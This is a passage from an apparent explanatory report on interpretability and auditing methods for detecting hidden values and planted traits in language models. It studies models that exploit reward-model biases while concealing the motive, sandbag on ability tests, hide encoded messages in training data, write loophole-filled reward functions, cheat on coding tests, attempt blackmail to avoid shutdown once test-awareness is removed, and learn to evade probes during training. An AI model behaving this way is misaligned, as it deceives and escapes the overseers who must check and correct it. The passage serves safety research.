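Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its utility across questions, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility one point higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models made more consistent choices, and the utilities fitted those choices better. Linear probes on the activations produced by each outcome's description could also predict the utilities, more accurately in larger models. This is reasonable evidence that a large model's stated preferences form a pattern, and that its activations contain information about that pattern.

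But the formula assumes a planner that usually chooses what it prefers and sometimes makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection therefore still applies, since other assumptions would give other values from the same choices. The models also only chose between descriptions and didn't have to act on their choices. Since the researchers trained the probes to predict utilities fitted to those choices, the probes' success doesn't independently confirm that the utilities are the models' values.

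*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for traits in a model's activations, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Given a description of a trait, another language model writes instructions that encourage it, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The researchers average the activations for replies that show the trait and subtract the average for replies that don't. The difference is a direction called a persona vector, and they can measure how far any new activation lies along it.

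They used these vectors to track how two small models changed when trained on various kinds of flawed data. How far a model shifted along a vector correlated closely (0.76 to 0.97) with how much more of the trait it showed afterwards. A developer could use this to notice that a teacher had become more sycophantic during training meant for something else. However, someone has to think of the trait first, and the vector comes from a model acting on instructions, as the con man's vector did.

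Researchers can test whether a direction v affects behaviour by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Steering with the evil vector made the models' replies more malicious. If a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the chosen direction has at least some causal influence. That is better evidence than a correlation, but it wouldn't have exposed the faulty probe. Adding (2, 1) to the model's activations would increase role-play and falsehood together, so the model would probably start lying in character, and the probe would seem to have passed its test.

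Steering can also push activations further than any normal input would. The result then shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Researchers can test this by removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

### Letting a network supply the concepts

A probe or persona vector can only measure something that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own list of concepts, by rebuilding each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary:

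h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is its strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The output is a list of the active directions, called features. A person or a language model then labels each feature from the passages that activate it most.

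A sparse autoencoder's labels can be wrong, and its dictionary may lack the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a preference model, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting the biases. Someone reading its output could notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes but miss that it does so to exploit a bias.

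### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which is designed to list the words in a model's vocabulary that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Suppose researchers slightly increase one number in the activations at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of all these effects. The effects depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average the table over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

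J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then read an activation h by calculating

softmax(W norm(Jh))

Jh estimates how h would typically affect the final activations. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into a score for every token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and researchers read the most probable tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by editing the activations it read. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

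They also split the activations for various concepts into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When they swapped the lens part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore reads a small part of the activations, but one that strongly affects what a model reports about itself.

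But a model can use information that never appears in the lens. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage set in the past and predicted the next word in the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers had asked about the tense directly. A teacher might also apply a value automatically, without the value appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues say that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads if it is practised enough.

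The lens also lists words without showing how they relate to each other. If "honest", "user" and "trick" appear, the teacher might be planning to trick an honest user, or it might have noticed a user trying to trick it.

Changing the activations can make such a list of words more informative. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the list included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it thought the scenario was a test.

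The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words suggesting a test. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is unusually direct evidence that a model may behave well partly because it recognises a test. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because in most of the other runs the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

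The lens can also pick up preferences that the model's text doesn't reveal. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, where there is no agreed right answer. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The model argued for that option 88 per cent of the time, but the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after the rejected option. The word appeared much more weakly when the reply began with the preferred option or a factual error.

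This comes closer to reading a value than finding the word "honest" does, because the signal depended on which option the model had preferred. However, the researchers already knew the preference because they had asked the model. "BUT" showed only that something in the reply conflicted with that preference, not why the model preferred one goal or what it would do to achieve it.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to separate a model's knowledge of bad behaviour from a tendency towards it. Gurnee and colleagues examined successive versions of a model that other researchers had trained first on documents about cheating at coding tasks, and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. At the start of the model's replies to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which were already common before the reinforcement learning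 began. The words alone don't show whether the documents created a tendency to deceive or only made deception a more prominent topic.

### Putting activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce

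‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

They measure success by comparing the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

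This objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If the verbaliser later describes a teacher as worried about fairness, some of that wording may come from Claude's assumptions about language models.

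Researchers can test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching changes to the rhyme. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results. Strong enough steering removed the rabbit from the model's rhymes, but it produced the intended change only about half the time.

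In a similar experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect. This suggests that the descriptions had captured a reason for the model's choice. But the behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur in the public version of the model.

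Even useful descriptions contain a lot of made-up content. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check these claims against the text the model was given, but claims about what the model intends can't be checked that way.

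*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstructing an activation well from a description shows only that the description contained enough information to identify the activation. Part of the description could still be false, just as a taxi passenger who asks for "the pink house beside the church" could reach the right house even if it is orange.

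*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports them with an experiment on one published autoencoder. The experiment used the autoencoder's reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the correct description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing (sample of 35, standard error of 6.7 percentage points).

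Denamganaï's explanation is that training never requires the autoencoder to tell a true description from a similar false one. A reader could also check the false claims here against the conversation, whereas a claim about whether a teacher's goal is to be fair or to seem fair would be harder to judge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) requires each separate claim in a description to be true of the activation, which is a stricter standard than good reconstruction.

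Natural language autoencoders can still reveal information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This is encouraging, although Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

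In the first 100 training steps, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, they became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the methods behind answers to maths problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

They also rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it for too long made them vague and hedged. A vague description can score well because it contains little that could be false.

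### Predicting what a model would do

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding suggests a more demanding test of whether a readout helps someone predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran such a test on ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program containing a function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, it wrongly described the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

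Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases, along with edits that made little difference. They showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors had only this text, while others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

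None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both models studied and for predictors from three companies, even after extensive attempts to find better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes helped the predictors, but cases where their output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor cancelled out these gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

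This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict a teacher's marks on unfamiliar answers. If a tool shows that a teacher represents fairness while it marks, the developer still doesn't know whether the mark would change if the student's name changed. The developer could change the name and run the teacher again, but that is ordinary testing, which works only for situations somebody can construct.

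The researchers let the predictors read activations but not intervene on them, because an intervention could have come close to revealing the answer. Interventions such as steering might have done better. Despite the negative result, readouts may still be useful for other purposes, since the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find traits that researchers planted.

Activations may contain little information about what a model would do if its input were different. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this when they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Descriptions of the activations improved only early in training, and better autoencoders didn't help. The information might be in the weights instead.

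### When a readout guides training

A developer who finds a readout that works fairly well would naturally use it to choose a teacher, or train a teacher until the readout looks good. Either use makes a good reading weaker evidence of the teacher's values.

If 100 of a developer's candidate teachers have bad values and a probe catches 95 of them, discarding those leaves only five bad candidates. This is useful, but the probe can't detect the remaining five, so running it again won't help.

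Now suppose the developer retrains the 95 until they pass. If each round is equally likely to improve a model's values or to teach it to avoid the probe, about half of the 95 will end up with bad values that the probe can't detect. Together with the original five, slightly more than half of the 100 will still have bad values, and all of these will pass, so passing is much weaker evidence of good values than it was before the retraining.

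Training directly on the probe's score can have the same effect more quickly. The dishonesty probe had weights of 2 for role-play and 1 for falsehood. If training penalises positive scores, the model can still tell the con man's lies without penalty once the role-play number falls from 2 to 0.5. The falsehood number is still 1, but the score is now 2×0.5 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5.

Many alignment researchers therefore oppose training on readouts. Steven Byrnes quotes two of their warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language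 models, unless interpretability someday becomes good enough to detect any bad thought.

Yet Byrnes defends a different version, based on his account of the human brain. People can feel distress because they believe that a friend they can't see or hear is suffering. Byrnes takes this to mean that something in the brain reads a person's beliefs and turns them into a reward. That reward changes what the person wants, but doesn't directly change the beliefs that produced it, so people don't automatically learn to stop believing that their friends are suffering.

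An AI could use the same arrangement if its beliefs and desires were in separate parts and trained differently. The readout would come from the beliefs, and the reward based on it would change only the desires, so training could not directly make the beliefs harder to read. Language models don't have this separation. Readers discussing the post suggested limiting the updates from this reward to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights.

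Even then, the protection would be incomplete. Byrnes later added that if the AI happened to try a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the readout, the reward could teach it to repeat the plan. He presents the idea as a research direction that isn't obviously doomed, and has no experiment showing that it works.

Researchers can also use what they learn from readouts without rewarding a model for a good reading. Chen and colleagues added the persona vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations while training it on data that would normally strengthen the trait. Because the vector was already supplied, training put less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and the model showed less of the trait when they removed the vector.

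Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers, based on Anthropic's constitution, when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but they never trained it on how to finish the task correctly. They then had it report, without interruption, on work in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

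Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22, but doing the same to the original model did not change its score. The training had therefore created representations that helped cause the better behaviour. On another test of deception, removing the directions for such words undid only part of the improvement.

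This is the most promising of these examples, because the researchers could check the lens against a change in behaviour. But the lens measures which words a model is ready to output, and the training taught the model to produce ethical statements. A developer who trained a teacher this way should expect "honest" to appear in the lens's output, so its appearance would be little new evidence about the teacher's values.

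Developers can preserve some independent evidence by keeping one method out of training and using it only for a final check. This check can still be fooled because all these methods read the same activations, so a change that defeats one may also defeat another. It becomes less reliable if developers respond to a bad result by training the teacher further and checking again. Developers who report a good final result should therefore also report how many earlier versions of the teacher failed the same check.

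## Blind audits of models with planted hidden traits

A developer who keeps one method back for a final check needs to know how often that check would catch a bad teacher. Audits of ordinary models can't provide that number, because when auditors find nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model has no serious fault or they missed one.

Researchers test audits by training a model to have a trait they choose, such as flattering every user. They give this "model organism" to auditors who don't know what the trait is, then compare the auditors' report with the trait they planted. If the auditors name the right trait in 12 of 20 such models, their detection rate is 60 per cent. Researchers can also measure how much a tool helps by running the same audits with and without it.

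### The first blind audit

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the first audit of this kind with human teams. The audited model was the one that adds chocolate to recipes because it expects preference models to like chocolate. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited it with their natural language autoencoder, the model learned this from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all preference models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like the chocolate bias, but others could do harm, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

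The auditors had to find the aim behind these habits, which is harder than finding the habits. Clancy would also have reason to fear that aim, since a student that has it has learned where its judge makes mistakes and exploits them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that teams identified the aim by looking at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. The result is encouraging, but four teams are a very small sample. If we treat them as a random draw from all possible auditors, the true success rate could be from about 19 to 99 per cent.

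Success also depended on the training data. Other researchers repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder served mainly as an elaborate way to search the data for documents that revealed the planted trait. A developer auditing its own teacher can also search the data, but a real fault might come from a few examples among billions, or from rewards, without any document describing it.

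The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar contest, in which the auditors did worse. One team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability, and another team tried to identify them. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), none of the study's ten detection methods, including some that read activations, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

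### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate, all from one Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in many replies. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy. Two behaviours would be particularly harmful in a teacher. One is hiding encoded messages about AI welfare in text, but only when the model believes it is writing training data. The other is leaving loopholes in the reward functions it writes, so that a model trained on them could collect the reward without doing the task.

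The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. They trained two on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. None of the four readily discloses the behaviour, and one model in each pair discloses it less readily than the other.

Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that it was looking for a planted behaviour. It could always chat with the audited model as a user would, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. They ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The table gives some of the results across all 56 models.

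| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's replies, from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

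The three best tools are black-box methods, which need no access to the model's activations. The improvement came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned all the results. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it succeeded in only 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of runs, about the same as with chat alone.

The 58.0 per cent is an average of two very different results. When the agent had the models continue raw text, it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the less reluctant models trained on documents, and in 82.6 per cent on the more reluctant ones. All four groups have the same number of models, so the agent must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. The difference is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce something similar when it continues raw text.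 A teacher that had picked up a fault from examples or rewards would have no such documents to repeat, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

The benefit of white-box tools also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the less reluctant models trained on documents, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent with the five white-box tools. On the less reluctant models trained on conversations, it rose only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent. On the more reluctant models, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. In the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

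Some individual results were better than these averages. One behaviour was a bias against regulating AI that appears only when the user mentions specific legislation. In one of the models with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features related to regulation and led the agent to ask about it. The agent found the bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

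No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent usually found it once it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent could then compare how the model treated people from different companies.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

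Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce evidence of the hidden behaviour without making the agent more likely to identify the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools too rarely or poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could prompt the model to continue raw text, it never did. When it could force the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

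Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

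Even with relevant evidence, the agent still had to form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

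A better auditor might close much of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget. The gap would still matter for a teacher model, whose faults might be less familiar than sycophancy. Testing an interpretability tool by checking whether its output contains the answer will overestimate how much the tool helps someone who doesn't know the answer.

### Looking for the motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent the chocolate-favoring model from the first blind audit and asked the agent to find the model's odd habits and their cause. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented biases in preference models. The agent could use a natural language autoencoder that the researchers had trained on general text without the documents about the Oxford study.

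According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with this tool and no access to the model's training data. Without it, the agent won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". (A reward model is another name for a preference model.)

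This is a substantial improvement, and a motive is closer to a value than a habit is. But the agent still missed the motive at least 85 per cent of the time, in a model trained on a detailed account of it. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the documents. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its output often mentioned individual biases but never the idea of exploiting them. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. Bazzani and Mossing have built versions that combine several layers and tokens, and these did better on their auditing tests.

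Searching the training data could work better than reading activations, as long as the agent searched the right part. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with the full data tended to assume the fault came from the later training and looked mostly there. The autoencoder helped these agents, but not those with only the early data, who usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

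### Training models to report on themselves

Shenoy and colleagues trained 682 models with known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in every conversation. They then trained a single low-rank correction, the introspection adapter, that made each of these models describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the adapter to a new model built from the same base model and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

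On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 models (89 per cent), so the agent's lower success rate suggests that it often couldn't tell correct descriptions from wrong ones.

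Wrong descriptions are the adapter's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues added it to models with no planted behaviour, it tended to make them claim behaviours from the adapter's own training. On the UK institute's sandbagging models, 33.0 per cent of the reports mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. One such report is therefore weak evidence. If an auditor thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a model was sandbagging, the report would raise it to

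(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19 per cent.

The adapter also works best on behaviours that a model acquired after the version used to build the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22 and 26 per cent of reports were correct when the researchers added the behaviour afterwards, compared with 8 and 10 per cent when the behaviour was already in the model on which they built the adapter. A developer might have no version of its teacher from before a fault appeared, and would then have to build the adapter on a model that already had the fault.

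Like other methods, the adapter had trouble uncovering motives. On a Llama copy of the chocolate-loving model, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases, including one the model had never practised. But in 100 answers, the model never said it was trying to please a preference model.

### When asking works just as well

Suppose a sparse autoencoder suggests that a model dislikes regulation, and the auditor asks the model about regulation and gets a revealing answer. The tool may have made the difference, but the auditor might have got the same answer by asking about a range of political subjects. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate these possibilities by controlling what its models would say about themselves.

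Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They trained some of the models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts, and some to give no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in other cases.

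Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, measured in nats (a unit equal to about 1.44 bits), beyond what the earlier decisions and the model's explanation already provide. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

for a predictor that makes the best possible use of everything it has. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can add anything.

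The results fit this. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as every white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best white-box methods improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods use gradients, which measure how much the decision would change if the model's representation of each fact changed slightly. The agent got no reliable benefit from sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens) or circuit tracing, which maps how a network's components affect one another. An automated search through 78 experiments found only modest improvements.

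Zhong and colleagues suggest that most of these tools mainly show which facts a model has available, not which ones its decision depends on. The 3 to 5 points are a small gain for such simple rules. But the models with false explanations most resemble a teacher that misleads its examiners, and looking inside those models helped somewhat.

### How the trait got there

Developers can apply the results of these audits to a real teacher only if the planted traits are about as hard to find as real ones. Several recent studies suggest that how hard a trait is to find depends on the training method, even when the trait is equally strong.

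Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless traits in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the trait appeared about equally often. Auditors still found the trait much more easily with some methods than with others, and the ranking of the methods changed from one trait to another. The most realistic method worked the trait into the preference data that had originally shaped the model's behaviour, and it usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

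Their teacher-student experiments bear most directly on Clancy's proposal. They used each of their models as a teacher and trained students on its output. The students started from a different original model, to prevent subliminal learning from affecting the results. The students showed the trait about as often as their teachers, but an auditor using an activation oracle identified it only 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for models that had acquired the trait directly. When the teacher had learned the trait from pairs of better and worse replies, the auditor identified it in the students 5.6 per cent of the time.

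This supports checking the teacher before it trains anything, because its students may show the same fault and be harder to audit. It also weakens the evidence from audits of directly trained models, since today's teachers have often learned from earlier models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves an unnatural style that helps auditors, while a student learns the trait from a teacher's otherwise ordinary writing. Their models had about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently. Their best audit results generally required comparing the model's activations with those of a version without the trait, and a developer might not have such a version.

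*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) shows that planting a trait can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to explain themselves. These models scored 14 per cent lower than the original model on a test of general conversation, and another model could easily tell their reasoning from the original's. In the paper's example, a model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. In such cases, an auditor gets no explanation because the training damaged the model, not because a capable model is withholding one.

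They then retrained the 80 models on pairs of better and worse answers, using the same hidden rules, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. It may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged. In the submarine, cake and Italian food models, the logit lens also revealed more about a trait when the model had kept more of its original abilities.

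This seems to conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that more realistic training makes traits harder to find. Wang and colleagues' own audits suggest that realism can make traits either easier or harder to find. They planted biases in medical models, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues say that these are only correlations, but the results do mean that nobody can correct a detection rate for realism by simply lowering it a little.

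The medical audits also support Zhong and colleagues' concern about what appears openly in models' output. The agent did best on models whose reasoning often mentioned the bias. White-box tools improved its results for the racial bias, but steering towards honesty worsened its results for a bias based on age.

### What a clean audit would show

We can use AuditBench's best tool to estimate what a developer should conclude when an audit finds nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of teachers have a hidden bad trait, that audits detect it 58 per cent of the time, and that they never report a trait in a teacher without one. Of 1,000 teachers, 100 have the trait. The audits catch 58 of these and miss 42. The 900 good teachers all pass, so 942 pass in total, and the chance that one of them has the trait is

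42 / 942 ≈ 4.5 per cent.

The audit was useful because it cut the risk by more than half. But this teacher still has about a 1 in 22 chance of having the trait, and the developer planned to use it for every later model.

The remaining risk depends heavily on the detection rate. If the rate is 31 per cent, as the same tool achieved on models trained on conversations, the risk is 69/969, or about 7.1 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, the upper figure for finding the chocolate-loving model's motive without its training data, the risk is 85/985, or about 8.6 per cent.

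Repeating the audit may not help, because some traits are much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent identified in 60 of 64 runs a concern for animals that leads the model to withhold information, but identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If each audit had an independent 58 per cent chance of catching any bad trait, two clean audits would leave about a 1.9 per cent risk that the model had one. In the extreme case, where audits always caught 58 per cent of traits and never caught the rest, further audits would leave the risk at 4.5 per cent, the same as after the first.

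The assumption about false alarms is harder to defend. The AuditBench agent always gives ten guesses, so it would give ten for a good teacher too, and no audit would come back clean. All 56 models have a planted trait, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a model without one. A developer would have to test each guess separately, which is fairly easy for flattery but much harder for unfair marking in a situation that hasn't come up yet. False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If audits wrongly flagged half of the good teachers, only 450 of them would pass, and the risk that a passing teacher was bad would be 42/492, or about 8.5 per cent.

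The detection rate for real faults is also unknown. The agent knew that the model had a hidden trait, so it had no reason to stop and declare the model safe. It was counted as successful if just one of its ten guesses was right, but a developer wouldn't know which guess to believe. The traits also came from narrow training on a single behaviour, which, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. A teacher's real faults might be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues' results support this concern, because three tools that had helped in audits of planted traits didn't help to predict behaviour that nobody had planted.

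Other differences would favour the developer, which could use a much stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, spend far longer on a single teacher, combine several tools and search the training data. The true detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than 58 per cent.

A developer could get a more relevant measure of auditors' accuracy by planting traits in copies of its own teacher model. It would need to use several training methods, including learning from another model, and include unmodified copies to measure false alarms. But the test would only measure how well auditors find the faults that the developer's researchers thought to plant.

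## What developers found in the models they released

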